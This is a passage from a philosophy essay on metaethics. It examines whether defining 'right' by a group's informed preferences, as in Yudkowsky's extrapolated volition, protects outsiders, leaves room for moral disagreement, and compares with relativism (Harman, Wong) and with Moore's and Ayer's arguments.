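At a weight of 0.4, ten individualists would leave the outsider alone, but ten devoted comrades would rob him. Insiders can be dangerous to outsiders without being selfish in the ordinary sense, and loyalty to each other can make them more dangerous.

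More information would not necessarily help. If the insiders believed that the outsider would lose only 2, they would be making the kind of mistake that Harsanyi's Ron made about his medicine, and learning the truth would correct it. But *w* is not a belief about the outsider, and hearing him describe his loss might or might not raise it. Rigid designation, which fixes the reference of "right" by the insiders' present minds, doesn't help much either. A pill that lowered *w* from 0.06 to 0.04 would not make the taking right, but if *w* is 0.04 to begin with, the taking is wrongly counted as right, and raising *w* later would not change that.

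The case shows that, on the group-preference view, the outsider's protection depends on the insiders' psychology, whereas most people would say it depends on what the taking does to him. It doesn't show that the view is selfish by definition. Butler's distinction applies to groups as well as to individuals, so although the wants that define "right" belong to the insiders, they can be partly about the outsider. A group whose members gave him a weight of 0.9 would have a morality that protected him well.

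### Three ways to protect the outsider

The obvious remedy is to let the outsider into the group. Whether this helps depends on how the group combines its members' wants. If *w* is 0 and the majority decides, he loses by ten votes to one. If the strength of each want counts, he wins, because his loss of 20 exceeds the insiders' total gain of 10. But with 21 insiders, the total gain would be 21, and he would lose. A rule that made an act wrong whenever any member objected would protect him completely, but it would also let a single bigot make mixed marriages wrong.

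A defender of the view would also have to say who else belongs to the group whose wants define morality. Butler asked a related question, "who is our neighbor", in *Sermon XII. Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*. He thought mankind was too large and remote for anyone's affections, so he took the word to mean the people we notice, can influence and have dealings with. By that test the outsider is a neighbor, since the insiders are about to rob him. But Butler was asking whom we should love, and a person can love a neighbor without letting the neighbor's wants define what is right.

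Animals fit badly into a group defined by informed wants. A hen wants things, but it is not clear what it would want after considering the arguments about farming, or whether it would still be a hen if it could consider them. If animals are left out, their suffering counts only as far as people mind it. Including everything that has wants causes worse problems. If enough spectators scattered across the universe wanted one prisoner to suffer, their wants could outweigh his, even if none of them ever learned what happened to him. Anyone who could mass-produce minds could also change what is moral by giving those minds the right wants. A defender could admit only conscious beings, or exclude cruel wants, but would need a reason to do so, and the natural reasons are moral ones. Yudkowsky does not widen the group in this way. He says that things like life and consciousness make a moral difference,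 but denies that it makes any whether a paperclip machine likes paperclips.

Another reply leaves the group as it is and relies on its members to care about outsiders. This is the simplest option, because it adds nothing to the definition. It is not far-fetched either, since plenty of people care what happens to animals they will never meet. Argument can also extend a person's concern, as the argument about slavery and colour was meant to do. In Yudkowsky's first dialogue, Subhan attributes this to an instinct for fairness, which holds that the tribe should have the same rules for everyone, while Obert calls it a triumph of three thousand years of moral philosophy. The disagreement matters because an instinct for equal rules *within* a tribe would do nothing for outsiders, whereas an argument that no one can consistently limit their concern to the tribe might help them a good deal.

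The drawback of this reply is that the outsider is safe only if the insiders turn out to be decent. A defender can point out that this is true in practice on any theory, because proving that robbery is wrong independently of what robbers want doesn't stop them. But a realist can at least say that the robbers are doing wrong. If informed insiders have a weight of 0.04, someone who defines "right" by their wants has to say that they are doing nothing wrong, and that the outsider's complaint is false if he uses the word as they do.

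The remaining option is to make impartiality part of the idealisation, as Firth did when he gave his observer no stake in the outcome. If the definition requires that *w* be 1, every insider opposes the taking, whatever his actual feelings. But the insiders' psychology then makes no difference to the result, because the definition already contains the substantial moral judgement in dispute, that an outsider's loss matters as much as an insider's gain. A defender who includes it has given up explaining at least this part of morality by what people want. Requiring impartiality also risks leaving people's wants with no content. In a city of saints who each wanted only that everyone should get what they want, nobody would want anything in particular, so there would be nothing for the others to help with.

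Harsanyi elsewhere proposed asking what a self-interested person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone affected, which appears to avoid the moral judgement. With eleven people in the lottery, he has ten chances in eleven of gaining 1 and one of losing 20, an average loss of about 0.91, so he would forbid the taking even if he didn't care about the outsider at all. This device has two drawbacks. It takes away the chooser's knowledge of who he is, while the rest of the idealisation adds information. Someone must also decide who is in the lottery. If it includes only the ten insiders, the chooser expects to gain 1 and approves of the taking. Saying that it should include everyone who matters brings back the moral judgement that the device was supposed to replace.

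Realists strongly question whether wants can produce impartiality at all, and David Enoch has built an argument for realism on this point. A defender of the group-preference view can combine the replies by counting the wants of all human beings and relying on humans to care about everyone else. This leaves animals and aliens dependent on human kindness. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is roughly the same position if human minds are as alike as he thinks.

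### Aliens with other values

Aliens raise another difficulty because they may have a morality of their own, or something like one. In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan describes the Space Cannibals, who evolved from carnivores and think killing is fun. Their society holds together because they have a strong sense of honour. They never kill anyone they have promised not to kill, and they take out vengeance contracts with private assassination companies. When they execute someone for driving through a traffic light, they auction the right to tear out the offender's throat. No fact or argument would persuade them that murder is wrong. They land on Earth and begin slitting human throats, laughing.

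On a view that defines "right" by human wants, the Cannibals are doing wrong, but they aren't mistaken about what is right, because they aren't trying to do what is right. Critics call this chauvinism. Humans and Cannibals follow different standards, and the critics ask why ours should be the one called "right". If we answer that it is ours, a Cannibal could give the same reason for calling the Cannibal standard "right".

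Yudkowsky rejects that answer. Asked why we should save children, he would say that children should live and be happy, a reason that doesn't mention humans. His critics reply that he picked this standard from all the possible ones by looking at human minds. Both points are correct if, as Chappell put it, wants fix what "right" refers to without being part of its meaning.

How serious the charge of human chauvinism is depends on what "chauvinism" means. If it means not caring what happens to aliens, the charge may be false, because a human standard can forbid torturing a Cannibal for fun. If it means refusing to let aliens help set the standard, the charge is true, but critics are unlikely to prefer the alternative. If the Cannibals joined the group and outnumbered us a thousand to one, killing people for fun might well become right.

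The charge is more serious when the strangers are human. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's theory on LessWrong, one participant said that an English speaker could treat Spaniards the same way, by saying that *ética* doesn't really mean "ethics" but refers to whatever Spaniards value. A slaveholder could likewise have said that abolitionists weren't talking about morality, only about abolitionism. Yudkowsky can reply that human beings are similar enough for their informed wants to overlap, while the Cannibals are stipulated to be too different. This reply depends heavily on a claim about human psychology, and the slaveholder could sincerely have claimed the opposite.

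Obert wants to make the stronger claim that the Cannibals are mistaken. When Subhan asks where the mistake is, Obert can only guess that they have a bad axiom. Subhan then asks whether human beings might have the bad axiom instead, and might be unable to discover it however long they thought. If so, the true morality could be a stone tablet reading "Thou Shalt Murder", with no reason given. Obert finds this unlikely, but he can't rule it out. Anyone who holds both species to a standard that depends on neither has to allow that humanity might be wrong and might never be able to correct its error.

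## Whether the definition leaves anything to argue about

The Space Cannibals and their human victims want incompatible things, but on Yudkowsky's theory they are not disagreeing about what is right. According to the moral-debate objection, defining morality by wants leaves ordinary people like Bob and Sally in the same position. G. E. Moore gave the classic version in 1912. He was attacking the theory that people who make moral claims only report their own feelings. Applied to abortion, his argument runs:

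1. On this theory, Bob's claim that abortion is wrong means that Bob disapproves of abortion, and Sally's denial means that Sally does not disapprove of it.
2. Both reports can be true.
3. If both can be true, Sally is not denying what Bob asserted, so they do not disagree.
4. But they do disagree.
5. So the theory is false.

Moore compared the pair to a man who says he likes sugar and another who says he doesn't, which nobody would call a difference of opinion.

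Moore thought we can plainly observe that step 4 is true, that one person sometimes thinks an action has a feature that another thinks it lacks. A single case is enough, because the theory is about what people always mean. He acknowledged that people may never call anything wrong unless they disapprove of it, and that their disapproval may be the only reason they do so. His argument shows only that they are not talking about their disapproval.

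The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson rejected step 3 because he thought that moral judgements express feelings and can conflict without being true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore at first conceded that Stevenson's view had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon returned to his own view and said he could not imagine why he had considered giving it up.

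### Ayer's reply

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), rejected step 4 instead. He thought that moral sentences assert nothing. In his view, telling someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" is like saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror. Sentences that assert nothing cannot contradict each other, so Moore's argument, if it works, refutes Ayer too.

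In Ayer's example, one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice. Moore thought it obvious that such people are disputing a question of value. Ayer answered that people never really dispute questions of value. When we argue with someone about an action, we try to show him that he has misunderstood the agent's motive, misjudged the effects or overlooked special circumstances. We hope that once he has the facts right he will feel as we do, and he usually does, because he has had much the same moral education. If he accepts all the facts and still feels differently, we stop arguing and say that his moral sense is distorted or undeveloped, which Ayer regarded as abuse.

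Ayer also allowed for arguments about consistency. If Bob condemns every action of a certain type, Sally can try to show him that a particular action is of that type. One such argument is that if slavery is wrong for you and your family, it is wrong for people of every colour. Ayer challenged anyone who doubted him to imagine an argument about value that did not come down to logic or fact.

Much moral argument fits this description. Bob and Sally could argue at length about when a foetus begins to feel pain and what happens to women in countries that ban abortion. But many philosophers came to find the account too narrow, a change that Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, traces to the end of the Second World War. If Ayer was right, the Allies and the Nazis differed in their basic desires, and truth and falsehood had no bearing on that difference. They could only work on people's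 feelings, which Nazi propaganda had done very well. Moral exchange about fundamentals would be "goading, not guiding", a phrase Smith takes from an earlier philosopher.

This explains why people wanted an alternative to Ayer's account, but an unwelcome account may still be true. A method that John Rawls described in 1951 raises a more direct difficulty for it. Someone settles the facts of particular cases, then tests a moral principle against them. If the principle conflicts with his own verdict on a case, he must give up whichever he is less confident about. Ayer could say that this is just a check for consistency, but logic shows only that the principle and the verdict are inconsistent, not which one to drop. People who argue about which to drop agree on all the facts and all the logic. They seem to be arguing about value, which is very close to what Ayer said nobody could imagine.

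Defenders of the group-preference view can accept most of what Ayer says about how people argue. But Ayer thinks that once people agree on the facts of a case, there is nothing left to be right about, whereas they think there is still a fact about what people would want after hearing every argument, including arguments like Rawls's.

### What Bob can get wrong

Richard Chappell's objection to Yudkowsky resembles Moore's, but concerns norms instead of feelings. Chappell wrote that, on Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's claim that abortion is wrong is true if and only if Bob's norms prohibit it. If they do and nobody disputes that, Sally has nothing to deny. Since moral disagreement exists, Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

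Yudkowsky's reply, in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, was that we may not suppose any such thing. Bob's norms are not a list of verdicts that he can look up. They are more like a short program with a very long output. Yudkowsky mentions a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, that has only six states and two symbols but prints so many ones before it halts that the number has 1,440 digits. Someone could know its rules by heart without knowing what it will do. He lists several ways in which Bob could be wrong about what his own norms imply:

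- Bob may have a fact wrong. If he believes that a foetus is aware of the outside world, correcting him might change his view of abortion without changing any of his basic values.
- He may have been confused about consciousness when he worked out what makes something a person. With a better understanding, he would state a different general rule about who matters for their own sake.
- An influence that he himself rejects may still be at work. Perhaps Bob grew up as a Christian and no longer thinks that this should count, but it tips the balance, without his noticing, whenever he weighs the considerations for and against abortion.
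- He may be wrong about metaethics. If Bob thinks that God's word determines what is right and that the Bible forbids abortion, he may adopt rules that he would drop if he knew there was no such authority. (Yudkowsky takes it for granted that there is none.)

This shows how Bob can be wrong, but not how Sally can disagree with him. She is not an expert on Bob's norms, and it would be strange if her claim were about them. Yudkowsky says that disagreement requires a common subject as well as the possibility of error, and he describes a common subject in a dialogue between an unrealistically sophisticated Bob and Sally. Each believes that most people would agree with him or her after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. Neither can fully inspect their own standards, so they can't be certain that they mean the same thing by "wrong". But if their standards are similar enough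 to give the same answer about abortion, they can treat it as one question, and at least one of them is mistaken. If their standards turned out to be irreconcilable, both would have been wrong to think that they disagreed.

Yudkowsky accepts that his paperclip machine and one that wanted only pencils would have nothing to disagree about, but he thinks it extreme to say the same about another human. In his view, even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if, when fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky adds that he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care was damaged.

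One reader objected that Yudkowsky would want the pill only because he already cares about people. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "damaged", not "missing", and that he valued humanity and wanted to stay with it. Another reader asked whether he would also take a pill to care *less* if it turned out that he cared more than most people do. The question matters because someone who would take the first pill and refuse the second must want more than to stay close to everyone else. He already has a view about which change would be an improvement, and a contented psychopath need not share it.

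### Chappell's rejoinder

Chappell answered that he was imagining a case in which Bob is right about his own norms, not claiming that people always are. He thought Bob and Sally could disagree even then, and even if neither would ever yield to rational argument. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody should treat moral disagreement as an irrefutable premise before explaining what it is. Chappell replied that the premise need not be irrefutable for its denial to be "a hefty bullet to bite".

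Chappell liked the dialogue as a description of everyday argument, but thought it left out why Bob and Sally expect to persuade each other. In his view, the concept of morality involves standards that all fully reasonable agents share. Human beings are not fully reasonable, so Bob might hold contradictory views that only brain surgery could change. Chappell would say that this Bob is mistaken. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky could say so, and asked exactly which facts about Bob determine his morality.

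A participant named Carl objected that this only moves the problem. A superintelligent machine that wanted nothing but pencils could understand human ethics perfectly and not be motivated by it. If Chappell calls the machine unreasonable for that, he seems to be defining "reasonable" by his own moral views. Chappell replied that he was not defining the word, because he took reasonableness to be basic. He pointed out that everyone needs such a standard. A mind that treats every sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow might update its beliefs perfectly in line with its starting assumptions and choose effective means to its ends, but it would still be thinking badly. Chappell concluded that there are "brute, unanalysable facts about what's reasonable".

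The sunrise example supports part of this conclusion by suggesting that good reasoning takes more than consistency. Yudkowsky has little reason to object, since he needs a way to tell valid arguments from flashing patterns. But the example only concerns beliefs about the sun, and it would take a further argument to show that a mind that predicts the sunrise correctly and wants only pencils is also reasoning badly.

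Stubborn Bob is less of a problem than Chappell suggests if he is just reasoning badly. Extrapolation is supposed to show what Bob would want if he could follow arguments that he would count as valid on reflection, not what he would say if he heard them now. A defender can therefore call him mistaken, but must say which repairs to his reasoning would leave him the same person. Bob is a more serious problem if he reasons well but has different basic values, because Yudkowsky then has to say that Bob and Sally are talking past each other.

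### Inside the group and across its borders

Critics who say that the group-preference view leaves people nothing to argue about may mean that members of the group cannot disagree with each other, that members cannot disagree with outsiders, or that the view is wrong about what they are arguing about.

The complaint about members fails if one standard applies to the whole group, as it does on Firth's theory, because Moore's step 2 is then false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point for relativists, whose theories allow people with shared standards to have incompatible moral beliefs.

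Yudkowsky's strict theory is harder to defend. On this theory, each speaker's "wrong" refers to that speaker's own extrapolated standard. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't, there are four possibilities.

| | Sally's standard allows abortion | Sally's standard forbids abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's standard forbids abortion | Both claims are true. | Bob's claim is true and Sally's is false. |
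| Bob's standard allows abortion | Sally's claim is true and Bob's is false. | Both claims are false. |

If Bob's and Sally's standards give the same answer, exactly one of them is right. They have a good reason to listen to each other, since an argument that would move an informed Sally would probably move an informed Bob. If their standards give different answers, they are either both right or both wrong. If both are wrong, each would, after learning enough, move to the position the other holds now. Chappell's counterexample is the case where both are right. Yudkowsky can say that this case is rare among human beings, but not that it is impossible.

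The complaint about outsiders is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the group. Moore noticed that if people making moral judgments only report the feelings of their own society, they can disagree with their neighbours but never with foreigners. On such a view, a Briton who condemned American slavery was not contradicting an American who defended it, which is a serious problem for the view. If the group is all of humanity, the definition rules out only arguments with beings like the Cannibals, and no such argument has yet taken place. Realists still count this against the definition, and they use a well-known thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to illustrate the problem. A defender may answer that humans and Cannibals would still disagree in attitude, because their wants could not all be satisfied.

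Enlarging the group therefore leaves more to argue about, but its informed members may then want such different things that the arguments have no answer.

### The wrong subject

Even if Bob and Sally contradict each other, their disagreement may not be about the psychology of informed people. Moore raised this objection to the theory that "right" means what most of mankind approves of. He argued that a man can be quite sure an action is right while doubting whether most of mankind approves of it, so the two thoughts can't be the same. Ayer similarly argued that someone who says people generally approve of some actions that are not right may be mistaken, but does not contradict herself.

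Ayer also observes that the word "wrong" can be used to describe people's psychology. An anthropologist may write that eating pork is wrong among a certain people, meaning only that it offends their moral sense. In Ayer's terms, this use of the word is descriptive, while Bob's is normative. The objection is that the group-preference view treats Bob's claim as a description too, of the psychology of hypothetical people.

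Moore and Ayer attacked definitions based on actual approval. To see whether their tests also work against definitions based on informed preferences, suppose a perfectly reliable source tells Bob, who opposes abortion, that informed humanity would want people to be free to have abortions. Bob might change his mind, or he might say that informed humanity would be wrong. If "wrong" *means* what informed humanity would want people not to do, the second reply is nonsense, like calling someone a married bachelor. It does not sound like nonsense, so the objection seems to work against anyone who offers the definition as an account of what people already mean.

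This objection has less force against someone who says only that "wrong" *refers* to what informed humanity would oppose. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was H₂O, and a person who denied that it was H₂O would have been mistaken about water without contradicting himself. Bob could be making the same kind of mistake. He would still be thinking about foetuses and pregnant women, as Yudkowsky insists, and not about anybody's preferences. The defender then has to explain what ties Bob's word to the wants of informed humanity, given that Bob would not accept that those wants settle what is wrong. Even if Bob changed his mind to agree with informed people, that would not show the tie exists, because he may think they are good judges of what is wrong without thinking that their wants make it wrong.

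Ayer says explicitly that his objections don't apply to proposals to replace our present concept, which is how Svavarsdóttir suggested defending Lewis's definition.

### The reformer

Moral reformers are a problem for any view that ties morality to a group, because they begin by disagreeing with nearly everyone in it. Take a town of 100 people in which 90 approve of duelling and 10, including the reformer, think it wrong. If "wrong" means that most people in the town disapprove, the reformer's claim is false. As she persuades her neighbours, each of her first forty converts gives up a true belief for a false one. The forty-first brings the opponents of duelling to 51, and duelling becomes wrong. The definition therefore implies that the reformer was mistaken until a majority agreed with her.

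Defining morality by informed preferences removes most of the problem, because a reformer can be right even when nobody agrees with her. If she points out that duels leave widows and orphans, and that being a good shot doesn't show that a man told the truth, she is supplying information and arguments that the group's idealised preferences already take into account. The people she persuades learn something, and the majority was mistaken from the start.

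The problem returns if people would reject the reform even when fully informed. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell, one participant, who avoided steak out of uncertainty about what morality implies for animals that may feel pain and fear death, asked whether facts about the brains of cattle could bring meat-eaters to agree. Somebody answered that he accepted those facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. This is weak evidence about informed preferences, since people can easily grant a fact in an online discussion without picturing it vividly or hearing every argument that bears on it. But if informed humanity would side with him, and "wrong" refers to what informed humanity would oppose, then a reformer who says that eating meat is wrong is mistaken, however good her reasons seem to her. Realists would say that informed humanity, rather than the reformer, could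 be mistaken.

On Yudkowsky's strict theory, she might still be speaking truly by her own standard. He says in the same discussion that if he held a value that would not convince a supermajority of fully informed people, he could properly fight for it and advocate it, but not build an AI that enforced it on everyone else. One reader asked why he would advocate something he knew he couldn't justify to anyone else. Another asked whether he meant that fighting for a value is fine as long as one isn't too effective at it.

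The second question has a reasonable answer: a citizen may campaign for a law without being entitled to seize power and impose it. The first is harder. If people would all reject a value even after hearing every good argument for it, honest argument won't persuade them for long. The reformer can still hope to change what they want by other means, but philosophers were dissatisfied with Ayer because of this kind of goading.

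### Argument as the test of a norm

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave argument a larger part in morality. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in an open discussion, after considering how it would affect each person's interests if everyone followed it. Under the rules of the discussion, anyone able to speak may take part, question any claim and introduce new ones. Speakers must mean what they say and agree only on the strength of the better argument.

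In the duelling town, the 90 could not settle the matter by outvoting the 10. The wives and children of duellists would have a say, and the others would have to answer the reformer's objection. Her protest would be part of the test that the norm has to pass, as well as a prediction of what her neighbours would want.

In principle, someone who understood human minds well enough could extrapolate what humanity would want without anyone else taking part. Habermas, by contrast, thought that people had to hold the discussion themselves, because each person is liable to misjudge other people's interests, and sometimes their own, and needs the others to correct them. On his account, Bob and Sally are arguing about whether everyone affected could accept a rule about abortion. This is much closer to what they seem to be arguing about than the psychology of imaginary people is.

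Habermas also held that anyone who argues in earnest has already accepted the rules of discussion, since nobody can claim to have convinced a person by silencing him. This may prove less than Habermas needs. A landlord could debate fairly with his tenants on Sunday and evict them on Monday without breaking any of those rules. He would need some further reason to act on the outcome of the debate.

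Actual discussions also leave people out and end before everyone agrees, so Habermas has to appeal to what participants *could* accept under better conditions, which brings him nearer to the group-preference view. Suppose everyone except one duellist agrees to a ban. Either he has an objection that nobody has answered, in which case the ban is not yet valid, or he is being unreasonable. To decide which, the others need a standard of reasonableness that does not depend on his agreement, and Chappell thought morality required such a standard.

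## Relativism and arguments between people with different standards

Relativists think two groups can know the facts and reason well and still have different moral standards, neither better than the other. Bob may then be right by his standards and Sally by hers. Yudkowsky's strict theory has the same result whenever two people's informed wants differ enough, so anyone who accepts that theory has reason to care how relativists explain the apparent argument between Bob and Sally.

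### Morality as an implicit agreement

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, published a well-known defence of relativism in 1975. The paper, translated into Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015), traces morality to implicit agreements within groups. For Harman, a group has an agreement if each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend the same. Members don't have to remember agreeing, and they may be unable to say exactly what the principles are. Players in an orchestra, for example, can often tell when someone has broken their shared understanding without being able to write it down.

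Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Harman thinks it makes equally little sense to ask whether an act is wrong without reference to some morality. People rarely mention which morality they have in mind because they assume their listeners share it. The relativity shows when someone says that you, as a Christian, ought to turn the other cheek, but that he himself intends to hit back.

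His thesis covers only what he calls inner judgements, which say that somebody ought or ought not to do something, or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. He gives their form as

> Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*),

which means roughly that, given the considerations *C* and the motivating attitudes *M* of the agent *A*, doing *D* is what *A* has the best reasons to do. Any theory needs something like *C*. Considering that you promised, you ought to go to the meeting, but considering that you are the dead man's only relative, you ought to go to the funeral. The relativism comes from *M*, which Harman takes to be the agent's intention to keep an agreement that the speaker also keeps.

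Harman includes *M* because he thinks that a moral demand applies to someone only if they have a reason to obey it, and that reasons come from a person's desires, goals and intentions. If well-informed, clear-headed people can have very different intentions, different demands will apply to them. The argument relies heavily on the second premise. Kant and his followers think that reason alone can move people to act, and Harman acknowledges that he is assuming they are wrong.

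Harman's view is close in practice to the group-preference view, although his agreements consist of what people actually intend rather than what they would want. He allows a demand to apply to someone who rejects it only because of ignorance or bad reasoning. He imagines a society in which everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, because of a myth that slaves are less than human. Other parts of the society's agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own a slave. Relative to that agreement, the owners ought to free their slaves, and a reformer who says so is right even if everyone else in the society disagrees.

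### Many adequate moralities

Harman's view places few limits on what a group might agree to. David Wong, another relativist, thinks that more than one morality can be true but that the functions of morality rule many out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, pluralistic relativism, as holding that morality exists to promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing. Human beings are fairly self-interested, so a morality that serves these purposes must include some form of reciprocity, the return of good for good. It must also leave room for personal relationships, such as family ties, because people need them to become capable agents with a sense of who they are.

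Wong thinks that several moralities meet these conditions. Some put individual rights first, while others are built around family and community. They often contain the same values but rank them differently. As support, he points to what he calls moral ambivalence, the experience of disagreeing with somebody, seeing that their position is reasonable, and losing some confidence that yours is the only right one. Bob might feel this about Sally if he is thoughtful.

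Wong's theory answers the complaint that relativists must accept any morality, but how many moralities it excludes depends on how one reads the functions it assigns to morality. A caste society may cooperate smoothly. If the flourishing of its lowest caste counts for less than other people's, the theory may allow its morality. If everyone's flourishing counts equally, the theory probably excludes it, but then the description of what morality is for already includes a judgement about equality, much as Firth built impartiality into his ideal observer.

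### Tolerance

People often suppose that relativists have to tolerate everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why most philosophers disagree. If moral claims are true only relative to a group's standards, then so is the claim that people ought to be tolerant, and in a society of zealous conquerors it may well be false. A relativist can condemn what the conquerors do and can also try to stop them. (Some psychologists have found that relativists tend to be more tolerant, but that does not show that relativism gives them a reason to be.)

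In 1984 Wong proposed that relativism supports tolerance when combined with the moral principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose our morality includes a right to free speech, and another society's morality permits censorship for the good of the community. If relativism is true, we may have no justification for interfering that the other society has reason to accept, and in that case the principle requires us to leave it alone. This gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept the principle. Wong took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist.

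Wong has since argued that every adequate morality must include what he calls accommodation, a commitment to live peacefully with people one disagrees with, to learn from them and to compromise. This is a better argument, since serious disagreement is inevitable and people have to cooperate despite it. But it relies on the part of his theory that applies to all societies, so it is not an argument from relativism.

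### Four accounts of one argument

Relativists still have to answer Moore's argument that if Bob and Sally each report their own standards, they do not disagree. Harman's first answer, in 1978, was that a relativist who makes a moral claim assumes that his listeners share his morality. If they do, they can really disagree with him. Dreier, who is also sympathetic to relativism, makes a similar point about the word "here". You and I can disagree about whether something is here while standing in different places, as long as "here" in our conversation means an area that includes us both. Dreier thinks this leaves part of the problem unsolved.

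Harman says that if two relativists discover that their standards really differ, they have been talking past each other and must stop making the claims they were making. That is hard to believe about Bob and Sally, who might well argue more fiercely after such a discovery. Philosophers have proposed at least four explanations of why they would keep arguing. In the table, Bob's standards forbid abortion and Sally's allow it.

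| Account | What each asserts | Can both be right? | Where the conflict lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in attitude | Bob asserts that his standards forbid abortion, and Sally that hers do not. | Yes. | Bob and Sally want incompatible things. |
| Assessor relativism | Bob asserts that abortion is wrong, and Sally denies the same claim. | Each is right by his or her own standards, but nobody can judge both to be right. | They accept and reject a single claim. |
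| Negotiation over a word | Bob applies "wrong" to abortion by his standards, and Sally withholds it by hers. | Yes, as each uses the word. | They support different uses of "wrong". |
| Moral bargaining | Each states what his or her own morality demands, and presses the other to accept it. | Yes, relative to each morality. | They want different terms for living together. |

### Conflicting attitudes

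C. L. Stevenson, whom Moore could not fully answer, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, in which people have wants or policies that cannot all be satisfied. Two friends who plan to dine together may both know everything about a restaurant with a band, yet one may want to go and the other may not. Stevenson thought that relativists had mistaken such conflicts for differences between reports, but relativists later borrowed his idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wong, James Dreier, and Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay among those who explain moral disagreement this way. Bob's and Sally's claims about their standards can both be true, but no law or custom will give both of them what they want.

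But conflicting wants are not enough for a disagreement. Two runners who both want to win a race have conflicting wants, but neither thinks the other is wrong about anything. A relativist can reply that moral attitudes are different because they concern how everyone is to behave, and because people press others to share them. A runner does not ask her rival to want her to win, whereas Bob wants Sally to oppose abortion and would think the argument unfinished until she did.

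If this reply is right and Bob and Sally disagree only in their attitudes, it is unclear why a relativist should still say that their sentences report anything. Expressivists explain the disagreement in the same way while denying that the sentences report anything.

Relativists have two reasons to resist. First, they can say that Bob's claim is false when he misjudges what his own standards imply, as he would if he had a fact about foetuses wrong. Second, they can easily explain sentences in which nobody takes a stand. Someone who says "If abortion is wrong, then paying for one is wrong" need not disapprove of either, so it is not obvious what attitude "abortion is wrong" expresses there. A relativist can say that the clause has its usual truth condition.

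Expressivists have narrowed the gap on both points by developing accounts of how people can call moral claims true, or say that those claims would hold even if everyone's attitudes changed. Björnsson, in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*, observes that relativists have made similar progress, and that if both succeed, the traditional line between their views and the belief in a single moral truth becomes less clear. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, considers philosophers who reduce moral and other normative properties to descriptive ones, as defenders of the group-preference view do. Critics often accuse these reductionists of relativism, arguing that their theories would make conflicting judgements true together. Streumer thinks that reductionists can answer by copying the expressivists, and that the remaining difference between reductionists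 and expressivists is then unimportant.

If he is right, a relativist who relies on disagreement in attitude no longer has a distinctive theory of moral language but can still explain moral argument. This matters little for Harman, who says in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that relativism is primarily a claim about the world, namely that nothing is right or wrong except in relation to some moral framework, and that what our sentences mean is a separate issue.

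### One claim and many judges

Assessor relativists, such as Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, aim to show that Bob and Sally contradict each other. In their view, "abortion is wrong" states the same claim whoever says it, but its truth depends on the standards of the person assessing it. A bystander who shares Bob's standards will judge that Bob is right and Sally is mistaken, and one who shares Sally's will judge the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no bystander can judge both to be right, since the same standards cannot make the claim both true and false.

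In Harman's example, Jack has a vegetarian morality and says that eating meat is wrong, while Jill, who does not share it, says that it isn't. Harman counts both claims as true because he assesses each by the speaker's own framework. He does not conclude that eating meat is both wrong and not wrong, just as he can count Jack's "I am sick" as true without concluding that Harman is sick. An assessor relativist would apply his own standards to both claims, so he would have to say that either Jack or Jill is mistaken.

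But if a claim's truth can vary, two people may not disagree just because one accepts it and the other rejects it. Suppose that "Bob is asleep" makes the same claim at noon as at midnight, and only its truth changes. Someone who accepted it at midnight would not be disagreeing with someone who rejected it at noon. Assessor relativists can answer that, even at noon, we judge the midnight remark by how things stood at midnight. On their theory, Sally judges Bob's remark by her own standards, so she has to count it as false and cannot set it aside as true for him.

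That is enough for a contradiction, but it doesn't explain why Bob or Sally should care about it. Bob can admit that his claim is false by Sally's standards and see no reason to give it up, because it is still true by his own. An assessor relativist will probably say that Sally keeps trying to persuade him because she wants him to stop opposing abortion, which is also Stevenson's explanation.

### Arguing over the word

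David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell proposed in 2013 that many apparent disagreements are negotiations over how to use a word, and in 2023 they distinguished several kinds of these negotiations. In one of their examples, two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses "torture" for any act that inflicts severe suffering in order to punish someone or extract information. The other uses it only for acts that cause pain on the level of organ failure or death. Both may be speaking truly, given what each means by the word. They still disagree, because each is recommending that others use the word the same way. The choice matters because people condemn and prosecute whatever they call torture.

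Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. On this view, when Bob and Sally argue about abortion, they use "wrong" for different things, and each is promoting his or her own use of the word.

Bob and Sally would probably say that they are arguing about abortion and don't care about vocabulary. We could test this by giving them two words, "wrong-B" for whatever Bob's standards forbid and "wrong-S" for whatever Sally's forbid. They would agree that abortion is wrong-B and not wrong-S, but neither would think that this settled their argument. Plunkett and Sundell have a good answer, which is that people can negotiate over a word without realising it, and that they care about the word's practical role. We blame people for doing what is wrong, teach children to avoid it and sometimes make it illegal. Bob and Sally would start arguing over which of the new words should have that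 role.

The more serious difficulty is the "should" in "how we should use the word". If Bob's standards imply that we should use "wrong" his way, and Sally's imply that we should use it her way, both may again be right, and Moore's problem returns. They could then negotiate over how to use "should", but that would only postpone the problem.

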